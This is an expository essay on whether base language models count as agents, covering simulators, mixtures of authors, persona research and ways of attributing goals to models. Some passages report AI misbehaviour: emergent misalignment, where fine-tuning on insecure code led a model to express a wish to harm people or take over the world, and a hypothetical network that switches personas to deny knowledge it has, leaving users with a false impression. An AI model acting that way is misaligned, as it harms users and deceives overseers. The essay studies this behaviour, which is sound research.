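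Retraining the model on its own wins gradually fixes this. The probability of starting with diamonds rises from ⅓ to ½, then to ⅔ and ⅘. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges to an optimal policy in finite problems of this kind if the first policy gives every action some probability.

Published results for Decision Transformers depend heavily on the training data. Chen and colleagues tested one on random data in Key-to-Door, a task in which the player must pick up a key, cross an empty room and reach a door. For simulated walking robots, they used data from partly trained and expert policies but none from random actions. *RvS* (2021) added results for robots using random-action data. The table compares Decision Transformers with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline method that estimates the value of actions.

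| Task and training data | Measure | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 random episodes | Success rate | 94.6% | 13.3% |
| Walking robots, random actions | 0 = random, 100 = expert | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Walking robots, medium and expert policies | 0 = random, 100 = expert | 100.8 | 99.1 |
| Gambling task, random choices | Average return, at most 1 | −0.02 | 1.0 |

Key-to-Door shows that a predictor can learn a good policy from records of random behaviour. About 3% of random episodes succeed, so 10,000 of them contain roughly 300 successes to imitate, and copying only the successful episodes worked equally well (95.1%). Random joint movements probably produce few or no examples of good walking. Luck is unlikely to explain the robots' poor score, because those tasks are nearly deterministic. Only the gambling result shows the error of treating a target as evidence.

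### Tests on language models

The padlock model at first learned only by prediction, like a base model, but it was tiny. Most of the relevant tests on full-sized language models use post-trained ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The paper then replaced the model's earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. It scored only whether each new addition was right, so a wrong earlier total did not by itself lower the model's score.

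Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were more accurate after long histories without errors, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse after errors. The list is in the prompt, so no facts are hidden from the model. But the history is evidence of how careful its writer is, and a predictor that continues a careless record will make more mistakes. The cause is similar to the one in the card game, where the model also predicted its next moves from a record of weaker play.

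Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the prompt. Removing the history also reduced the problem in models that don't reason first, which gives the second explanation some support.

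Being good at a problem gives a model only limited protection against wrong answers earlier in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without such answers, and measured how strongly accuracy in the two conditions was correlated. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.30 after two wrong answers of its own, about zero after ten, and 0.39 after one error by the user. Because the numbers of errors differ, these results don't show that a model's own errors are more misleading than a user's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was about 0.7 in both cases.

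*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a pattern in bandit problems similar to the one in Ortega and colleagues' simulations. The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, became more certain of an action the more often it appeared in the prompt, even if its reward was low. The paper suggests that this is an artifact of supervised pretraining. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the 27-billion-parameter model was also pretrained to predict the next token, and it chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time.

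The most direct comparison of base and post-trained models concerns the ability to tell one's own tokens from other text, which the intervention rule requires. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of a model's predictions (how widely they spread over possible tokens) as it read its own responses and those of other models. The base version of OLMo-3 32B showed essentially no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the entropy of its predictions was lower on its own text when that text appeared in the assistant's turn, and later stages of post-training extended the effect to other formats.

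A base model can still react to statistical oddities in what it has written. When G. and Lindsey sampled from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B at low temperatures, its entropy fell as the text grew longer, while at a temperature of 1.0 it stayed roughly flat. The model's later predictions became more confident because low-temperature text contains few surprises, even though the sampling rule, not the subject, made the text predictable.

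Even if a post-trained model can tell its own text from other text, it may not apply the intervention rule. Its entropy could be lower on its own responses because it has settled on a plan for the answer, or because it has become more confident in a guess like "Maxwell". To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to hide a fact from the model, sample a guess, and compare the model's later confidence in that guess with its confidence after a knowledgeable person gave the same answer.

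### A poor agent or no agent

One can argue that self-delusion makes a base model a poor agent, which is still a kind of agent, rather than only an observer whose predictions someone has misused. People also come to believe their own guesses, and we still consider them agents. Ortega and colleagues themselves describe pretrained language models as "agents that can generate actions".

This reply succeeds under the policy definition, which does not require competence. Conditioning and intervening are both ways of computing action probabilities from a history, so both give a policy.

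The error is a bigger problem for the claim that a model acts on its predictions of consequences. Suppose someone offers to reveal where the prize is for a fee of 0.2. Opening a box at random is worth 0 on average and opening the right one is worth +1, so buying the hint gains 0.8. But a self-deluded model predicts +1 whichever box it opens, so a program that chose actions by the model's predictions would never buy the hint. Direct imitation wouldn't buy it either, because the experts already knew where the prize was and never bought hints. Anyone who attributes the goal of finding the prize to this model has to explain why it would turn down a hint worth much more than its fee.

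Self-delusion depends on what the model can observe, so it can't settle in general whether a base model is an agent. If a note on the table gives the location of the prize, and the training records included such notes, the same model will open the right box and correctly predict what is inside.

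## The model as a simulator of agents

A base model can continue either a physicist's lecture or a crank's pamphlet as its author would, so it is not obvious whose actions the model's outputs are. The philosopher David Chalmers raised this problem in Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' 2020 collection, *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. He thought GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, since it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents" and to an engine that could drive many such systems, and suggested that it might be better to assess those systems for agency. In the same collection, Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave the example of GPT-3 taking on the name and views of the speaker that the prompt introduces. It praises science as Sarah, who likes it, and criticizes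 science as Bob, who thinks it is nonsense.

### Simulators and simulacra

The pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea in *Simulators*, a 2022 essay on LessWrong. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds adopted its vocabulary in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They define the *simulator* as a base model combined with a sampling loop and a suitable user interface. A *simulacrum* is a character or process that appears in a rollout. On this view, the simulator is like the laws of physics, which govern a fox and the hare it is chasing without favouring either. The weights determine how a text develops from any starting point, and the prompt supplies the starting point.

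One rollout can contain several simulacra whose goals conflict. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, quotes a passage partly written by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the passage, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to track what each character wants and knows, but nothing suggests that it prefers either of them to get the job. Other simulacra aren't agents at all. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives the example of a description of a stream in a forest, which it contrasts with a speech that urges people to recycle.

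Bereska and Gavves also restate the most ambitious claim in janus's essay, the *prediction orthogonality hypothesis*, which says that a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any objective, with any degree of skill. This is because log loss scores a prediction against what the author wrote next, regardless of what the author was trying to achieve or how well they succeeded. In Bereska and Gavves's example of a story with a hero, adding a villain makes the text more realistic, because stories usually have villains, even though it makes the hero worse off.

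The hypothesis is about what a model can do, but in practice a model can't simulate a chess player much stronger than its own knowledge of chess allows. The training text also makes some characters much easier to produce than others.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a base model in a chat program to a performer in improvised theatre. A conventional actor studies one part in advance, whereas the model never commits to a single character. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. Asked to think of an object, a person picks one and answers questions about it. The model picks nothing and produces answers that fit its earlier answers. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all, and if the player regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. (A program could prevent this by having the model first write down an object in hidden notes.)

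According to Shanahan and colleagues, characters work the same way. Many are compatible with the opening of a conversation, and each new line rules some out. Shanahan's later paper *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the model as maintaining a distribution over possible characters and notes that a user can rewind the conversation and take another branch.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has "no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense". It can do whatever any of its characters can do, so in one respect it is more powerful than they are. But it lacks even the simulated beliefs and preferences that a character can have.

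### A mixture of authors

The simulator view has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that each document in a corpus has one author, that author k wrote a share wₖ of the documents, and that author k chooses actions according to a policy πₖ. The reader never learns who wrote what. After a history h, the best prediction of the next action a is

p(a | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) πₖ(a | h).

This is an average of the authors' policies, weighted by how probable each author is given the text so far. The weight P(k | h) starts at wₖ. Each action then multiplies it by the probability that author k would have taken that action, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

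Suppose two equally common authors repeatedly choose between left and right. One prefers left, the other prefers right, and each follows their preference 90% of the time.

| Actions so far | Probability that the author prefers left | Probability that the next action is left |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| left | 90% | 82% |
| left, left | 98.8% | 89% |
| left, right | 50% | 50% |

After one "left", the chance of another is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two, it is about 0.89, and with more it approaches 0.9, which is how often the left-preferring author goes left.

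Without a prompt, the model does no better on average at either author's goal than a coin tossed for every action. If the left-preferring author gains a point for every "left" and loses one for every "right", the model's rollouts earn that author an average of zero, and the same is true for the other author with the scoring reversed. But individual rollouts are far more consistent than coin tosses. In a run of ten actions, at least eight go the same way in 93% of the model's rollouts, compared with 11% for a fair coin. Someone who saw one rollout would have good reason to say that whatever produced it had a preference, even though a thousand rollouts would include about as many that go mostly left as mostly right.

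Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. One type believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The training data consisted of 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who had written them.

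When Andreas sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second and the remaining 36% only with the third. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's hidden state partway through an article. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for articles of the first type, it produced statements from A 89% of the time. Andreas denies that the network as a whole is an agent with something to communicate, because its articles taken together express no coherent set of beliefs. But with the right hidden state, it acts like an author with coherent beliefs.

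In Andreas's account, a real author's beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which leads to a text. Only the text appears in the training data, so predicting it well requires some inference about the author's beliefs, desires and intention. For example, if an article begins by arguing that rutabagas are sentient, the next sentence depends on what else someone with that view would believe, even though few documents in the corpus make similar claims.

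Andreas finds signs of such inference in full-sized models of the time. A network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017 had a single unit whose value showed with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, although the network never saw the star ratings. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Another example uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Neither prompt contained any of the answers, so the prompts affected truthfulness by changing the kind of author whose text the model was continuing.

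Andreas acknowledges that these tests are narrow. The models also often produced text that didn't fit any coherent author. One wrote that its narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that their mother had always made it for them in childhood.

### When a sampled action settles the matter

Suppose the model generates the sequence of lefts and rights itself. It samples "left", which had a probability of 50%, and then predicts as though the author were 90% likely to prefer left. No author existed before the sampling began, so the sampled action can properly settle which character the text is by, just as it can establish that a ship's captain has a limp. A similar update was self-delusion in the game with the prize and the frog because the prize was already in one of the boxes before the model acted.

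A model that treats its own actions as evidence about which author is writing produces rollouts with exactly the same distribution as the documents in the corpus. If it mistakenly treated them as interventions, the probability of each author would stay at 50%, and the model would write a string of coin tosses, which neither author does.

A sentence sampled from a base model can establish what a character believes and still mislead readers about the world. If the model is writing the part of a doctor and samples "it's only a sprain", the later lines should come from a doctor who thinks the ankle is sprained. That is enough for a short story. The same tokens could also make up a conversation in which a real patient typed the description of the ankle. The diagnosis would still be a good guide to what the character believes, but it would be no evidence about whether the patient's bone is broken.

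### Predicting an author and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejects the word "simulator" in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. A writer can list products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a predictor that sees only the product must factor it. Scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing the results, but a predictor has to guess them beforehand. An author may also spend an hour on a verse that the network must predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

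Yudkowsky also gives the example of an actress playing an error-prone person. She has to work out which errors that person would make, but she can get them right without being equally error-prone herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if networks trained on this task ended up thinking like people.

The two-author example illustrates his point on a small scale. Each author needs only a habit, but the predictor must also infer whose text it is reading, so the network is more than a collection of characters. Making that inference well doesn't require a preference for left or right. Likewise, the ability to factor the products would be remarkable, but it wouldn't require the network to have preferences.

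Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger against the idea that a model of human text must be humanlike inside, or limited to human ability, than against the claim that the goals belong to the characters. Commenters on his essay also pointed out that its title describes the models, while most of the argument is about the task they are trained on. Perfect performance on that task would require factoring enormous numbers, but a real network can do badly on the lines that depend on this and have a higher loss.

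### A description of the text or of the network

"The model is a simulator" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that rollouts, the text produced by repeated sampling, develop as though authors and characters were behind them. The stronger claim is about what happens inside the network. Bereska and Gavves make a version of it in their *simulator hypothesis*, which holds that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the causal processes that produced the text. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its simulacra internally.

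The mixture formula can't establish the stronger claim. In the two-author example, let d be the number of lefts so far minus the number of rights. The correct prediction for "left" is then

(0.9 × 9ᵈ + 0.1) / (9ᵈ + 1),

which gives 0.82 for d = 1 and 0.89 for d = 2. A program that counts lefts and rights and applies this formula makes the same predictions as one that stores two authors and weighs the evidence for each. One could even describe the data as the work of a single author who tends to repeat earlier choices. Good predictions alone don't reveal which of these descriptions fits the mechanism.

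To decide between these claims, researchers have to examine and change the network's internal states, as Andreas did with the hidden states of the encyclopedia model. The network had a variable that tracked the type of author, and changing it changed what the network wrote. This result supports a modest form of the stronger claim, though tracking an author's type is much less than simulating the author's thinking.

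Training also doesn't guarantee that a network will work in this way. Log loss constrains a network's outputs on the training text, but networks with different internal workings can produce the same outputs on that text and different outputs elsewhere. Further training can also change a network's internal workings. For this reason, Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after reinforcement learning.

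### Personas inside trained models

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns post-trained models, though some compares them with their base models. Marks and colleagues collect this evidence to support their *persona selection model*. On this view, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose responses users read.

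The account explains an odd result known as *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. People who slip vulnerabilities into someone else's program are more likely than most to be malicious, so the training examples are evidence about the character who wrote them, just as each "left" was evidence about the author in the mixture. The model did not become broadly misaligned when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits the account because someone who supplies insecure code on request may simply be helpful.

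Researchers have also found internal variables that behave as the persona account predicts. Marks and colleagues describe three such studies:

- Wang and colleagues (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening or weakening it increased or reduced the bad behaviour. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.
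- Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a network's activity, which they call *persona vectors*, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and fine-tuning both moved the model along these directions.
- Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis" that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing a model away from the Assistant's end seemed to make it forget that it was an AI assistant. The axis also exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters.

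The third finding is the most relevant to base models because it suggests that the Assistant began as a region in a space of characters that pretraining had already formed. In further support, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a pretraining corpus made the model behave worse, even after post-training. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect.

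These findings make the stronger reading of "simulator" more credible than it was in 2022, though they concern traits and types more than complete characters. A direction for sycophancy is more like the sentiment unit in the Amazon network than a simulated person. Marks and colleagues also caution that features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it acquires later. If so, researchers will mostly find features that support their account.

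Marks and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version. The prompt was a message from a user about to toss a coin. If it came up heads, the model would have to calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it came up tails, it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message ended just before the result, so the next word was the user's, not the Assistant's. The post-trained model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks that the model was known to like and dislike, and it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it liked. The base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

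We would expect the base model's result from a predictor that has no preference about how the coin lands. The result doesn't rule out that the base model has preferences, since the tasks were chosen to match the likes and dislikes of the post-trained model. The post-trained model's result is harder to explain as pure prediction, because a real coin is fair and the Assistant wasn't speaking.

Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, which differ in how much agency they attribute to the network itself. The network has the most agency in the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, where it has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The coin result would then mean that the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. The network has the least agency in the *operating system* view, where it is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant. In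 that case, traits of the Assistant may have spread into everything the model writes, including the user's lines.

Other observations count against a strong shoggoth view. When given the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a line in a data file and continued the file. A network with a settled purpose of its own might show some sign of it when the Assistant is absent. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right and say the answer may change as post-training grows. The operating system view is the usual one for base models, and the coin experiment gives no reason to abandon it.

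### Network, prompted network or character

Whether a base model is an agent depends partly on whether the question is about the network, the network with a particular prompt, or a character in the text.

The policy definition applies to the first two. Fixing the prompt c turns the sampled network's policy into a narrower one, π(a | c, h), which covers only what happens after that prompt. In the two-author example, the unprompted network is equally likely to start left or right, but after the prompt "left, left" it goes left 89% of the time. Predicting what a deployed system will do requires the prompted network's policy, because the unprompted network's policy covers every character the network could write.

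A character describes the policy that the prompted network approximates, and is not a separate policy. When a model writes a story in which David decides to write a lukewarm reference and Linda doesn't know about it, the same sampler produces the words for both his decision and her ignorance. David therefore has no interface of his own for receiving observations and taking actions. A harness can supply one by sending his lines to a user or a tool and adding the real replies to the text, but the prompted network still chooses the lines.

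The approximation can be close for the next action and still be far off in a few rollouts. After "left, left", the mixture goes left next with probability 89%, against 90% for the left-preferring author. Yet in one rollout out of 82, the text turns out to be by the other author and goes right about nine times in ten from then on, which the left-preferring author would almost never do. For a system that takes thousands of actions in each of thousands of conversations, those rare rollouts could matter more than the difference of one percentage point.

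Under the goal definition, the character David is a candidate for the agent because he plainly wants the job, but he can steer events only in the story. When a model's text controls an email account or a bank account, the prompted network and its tools steer events outside the story. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the line between playing an agent and being one then starts to look "a little moot". They observe that someone who had sent money to a fraudster would take little comfort in learning that the fraudster was only a role.

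The learning definition does not apply to any of the three objects. A character may have learned from experience, but that experience is fictional, and pretraining did not reinforce any of the model's outputs for their consequences.

Assessing only the characters can also miss behaviour that matters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know who won and Alice is never asked. The user still gets a false impression from a system that could have answered. The switch from Alice to Bob is part of the prompted network's policy, so examining either character would not reveal it.

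## How goals can be attributed to a model trained without reward

The goal definition requires a system to steer outcomes toward a goal, but the base model has no reward function from which we could identify its goal. Suppose a network has learned to predict two authors, one who repeatedly chooses left and one who repeatedly chooses right, and each choice now moves a cart one step along a track. Sutton would say that the network has no goal and only computes probabilities. One could also say that its goal is to predict accurately. Another option is to attribute the goal to the current character, so that after "left, left" the goal is to move the cart left, and the goal would change with the prompt. Finally, the network as a whole might have acquired a goal during training, such as keeping the cart near the start, which it pursues whichever author it is imitating.

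### Training objectives and learned goals

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that a network isn't necessarily trying to predict the next token just because training made it better at doing so. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person solving a math problem is usually thinking about neither, and a monk can use a brain that evolved this way to take a vow of celibacy. Alexander also describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as its place in the line as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Next-token training explains why this mechanism exists, but one couldn't have worked out the mechanism from the loss function.

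Alexander is answering people who say language models cannot really think because they only predict tokens, so the essay is more about thought than goals. Applied to goals, the argument shows that a network trained to predict could want something other than accurate predictions, but it gives no reason to believe that the network does. The comparison with evolution is also weaker for goals than for thought. Evolution selected whole organisms for what they brought about over a lifetime, which favours animals that want food and mates. Log loss does not similarly favour networks that want the text to turn out a certain way.

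Log loss might not remove such a preference either. Suppose two continuations are equally frequent and a network with a slight preference for one of them gives it a probability of 51%. This raises the average loss by only 0.0003 bits per choice, but over 10,000 choices in rollouts it would change about 100 outcomes. A preference that affects outputs only in situations absent from the corpus would not raise the loss. A low loss is therefore compatible with the network having a goal of its own, and any evidence for such a goal has to come from something other than the loss.

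### Accurate prediction as a goal

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung attributes the goal of accurate text prediction to sufficiently complex foundation models. He bases this on Daniel Dennett's view of goals rather than on the loss function. On this view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour, and Dung requires no deeper cognitive state. A chess program has a goal because its opponent can sometimes understand it better by assuming that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator has none because it doesn't continuously seek out or maintain any state.

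The prediction goal helps explain some otherwise puzzling behaviour. In the TruthfulQA tests, a language model gave fewer false answers when the prompt attributed them to a careful professor. We would expect this if we assumed that the model was trying to continue the text accurately, but not if we assumed that it was trying to tell the truth.

But Dung's reason for excluding the calculator seems to exclude the base model too. If someone changes a word in a rollout, the model continues from the new word and doesn't steer the text back to where it was going. A rollout also has no real next token for the model to predict correctly. Pretraining text does, but the training program responds to the errors, not the model. We can predict a base model's behaviour just as well by saying that it continues text as the likely author would as by attributing to it the goal of accurate prediction.

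Dung's claim is modest, because goal-directedness is only one of his five dimensions of agency. The others are autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. He also distinguishes a minimal form of goal-directedness from a more demanding one, which requires a system to represent how valuable outcomes are, represent separately which actions lead to them, and combine the two when it chooses. He thinks language models without added tools lack even minimal efficacy, because they produce only text and someone else has to act on it.

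### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers goals from behaviour. Given a policy or a record of actions, it looks for a reward function that the policy maximises. In a 2000 paper on algorithms for this problem, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything fits every policy, because all policies then have the same return and are therefore optimal.

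Any deterministic system trivially maximises a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that any measure of goals needs a way to avoid this trivial result. They suggest either looking only at effects outside the system's own actions or penalising complicated reward functions.

Even sensible candidate goals can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the can-collecting robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low. Its goal may be to collect cans, but a reward for time spent searching could produce the same behaviour. An experimenter could test this by putting the robot in a building where searching never finds a can but people regularly bring cans to the door. The robot would learn to wait at the door if its goal were to collect cans, but would keep searching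 if its goal were to search.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, made a change of this kind in a simulated maze. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a post-trained OpenAI model, which could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the target square, the model picked up the key in every run. This behaviour fits both a goal of reaching the target and a goal of collecting keys. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went toward the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs.

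Neither goal fits these results exactly. The model may be weakly attracted to keys, or it may act as characters in games usually do, since keys in games are rarely useless. Mistakes also make the results harder to interpret, because a wrong move can reflect either a lack of skill or a different goal. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that an observer who can design environments freely can in principle identify an agent's goal. But the proof assumes that the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to each new environment, which they think is unlikely to be true of language models.

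They therefore also examined the network's internal activity, and could decode from it both a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the target, and several planned moves. After the model had reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less about the map and more about the next move. This is better evidence of goal pursuit than the moves alone, but the prompt had specified where the model should go.

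### Reading the logits as values

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the system always takes the best action, which a sampled language model doesn't do. *Maximum-entropy* methods assume only that it takes better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, including what is likely to follow and a bonus for keeping later choices random. β measures how consistently the system favours high-value actions. The system acts at random when β = 0 and comes closer to always taking the highest-value action as β grows.

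The last step of a language model has the same form. The network computes a number for each token, called a *logit*, and turns the logits z into probabilities by calculating exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b). If we set β to 1 and treat each logit as a value, the formulas are identical. Any base model sampled at a temperature of 1.0 therefore behaves exactly like a maximum-entropy agent with some reward. We can even calculate one such reward. When each token leads to a single new state s′, it is

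r(s, a) = z_a(s) − log Σ_b exp(z_b(s′)),

without the second term if the token ends the text. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 after "the" and gives "cat" 1/8, "dog" is worth 2 bits more than "cat" on this reading.

An implied reward can also be calculated from the logits of an untrained network with random weights, so the existence of one is no evidence of a goal. The reward also isn't unique, because adding the same number to every logit at one position moves reward from one token to another without changing the probabilities.

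| Logits used | Reward for "dog" | Reward for "barked" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | −1 bit | −2 bits | −3 bits |
| The same, with 5 bits added to every logit after "the dog" | −6 bits | +3 bits | −3 bits |

The first row is the log-probability reward of Xu and colleagues. In the second row, "dog" looks like a sacrifice that leads to something rewarding. Both rows describe the same model, so we can't tell from its probabilities whether the model produces "dog" for its own sake or for what comes next. This matters for Butlin's account, which depends on instrumental value.

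The probabilities also don't separate how strong a preference is from how consistently the system follows it. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the odds of "dog" over "cat" from 4:1 to 16:1. We could say that the system now follows the same values more consistently, or that its values have doubled.

The maximum-entropy reading shows that output probabilities alone can never prove that a base model is not pursuing a reward. But one has to run the network on a new piece of text to find the implied reward for it. The reward is therefore a poor candidate for a goal by Dennett's standard, because it predicts nothing beyond what the network's probabilities already predict.

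### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent would change its policy if its actions had different consequences, provided it had a way to learn about the change. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. These figures would reverse if the cheese were on the left with probability 0.9 instead, or if the ice reversed three quarters of the mouse's steps. A mouse that had learned of either change would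 go left.

A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice, so it values its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to reinforcement learning but not to language models, though their approach suggests how to extend it. They count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. They generally don't count the frozen policy, because it no longer adapts. They also count a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, as an agent whose utility is the accuracy of its estimates.

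By the same reasoning, the pretraining process (the network and the program that updates it) has the goal of accurate prediction. If a developer changed the loss to score predictions of the token after next, training would produce different weights. But pretraining doesn't have the goal of making text easier to predict. Even when the model's text enters later corpora, training doesn't adapt to that influence, as in the example of the table and the legal notice.

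A base model's weights don't change after training, but its prompt can include information about a change in its environment. Kenton and colleagues describe a thermostat whose heater someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold. Suppose a base model instead controls the heater by continuing a log in which an operator keeps a room warm, and the log includes a note that the heater now cools. A capable model would probably leave the heater off, because an operator who had read the note would do so. If the operator were running a cold store, the same note should make the model switch the heater on. The goal in each case comes from the log, which favours the view that the goal belongs to the character.

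A few variations would make this a proper experiment. If the note also said that the switch was disconnected, a system acting for the sake of the temperature would have no reason to respond to whether the heater warmed or cooled, so a model that still changed its behaviour might be reacting to the wording. The experimenter could also alter the heater without a note, so that only the temperatures in the log showed the change. Even a clear pass would depend partly on the frame, because one could call the note an observation and say that the model's policy had stayed the same.

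### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, puts a number on Dennett's idea that a goal is useful if it predicts what a system does. MacDermott and colleagues start from a possible utility function U and consider the maximum-entropy policies for it, from random to perfect. They then measure how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than uniform guessing does. In a Markov decision process, the formula is

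MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log (1 / |A|) ) ],

where π is the system's policy, π_β is the maximum-entropy policy for U at a given β, and |A| is the number of possible actions.

Suppose a mouse that can see the cheese goes toward it 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log loss is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 1 bit, because β can be negative.

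The measure gives a less intuitive result for the network that moves the cart. Without a prompt, the network is equally likely to move left or right first, and its second move repeats the first 82% of the time.

| Possible goal over two moves | MEG |
|---|---|
| As far left as possible | 0 bits |
| As far right as possible | 0 bits |
| Away from the start, in either direction | 0.32 bits |

Without a prompt, the network shows no sign of either author's goal. It appears instead to have the goal of getting away from the start, which neither author has and which seems to result from mixing the two. After the prompt "left, left", its next move has a MEG of 0.50 bits for going left, close to the left-preferring author's 0.53 bits, so the prompted network looks like an agent with that author's goal.

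The adaptation test shows that the goal is only apparent. Suppose the network first moves the cart right, and someone then carries it to a point three steps left of the start. A system with the goal of getting away from the start, and with access to the cart's position, would now go left. The network would still go right 82% of the time, because its move depends on its earlier one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this kind of weakness in MEG, which applies only to situations in which someone has observed the system. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

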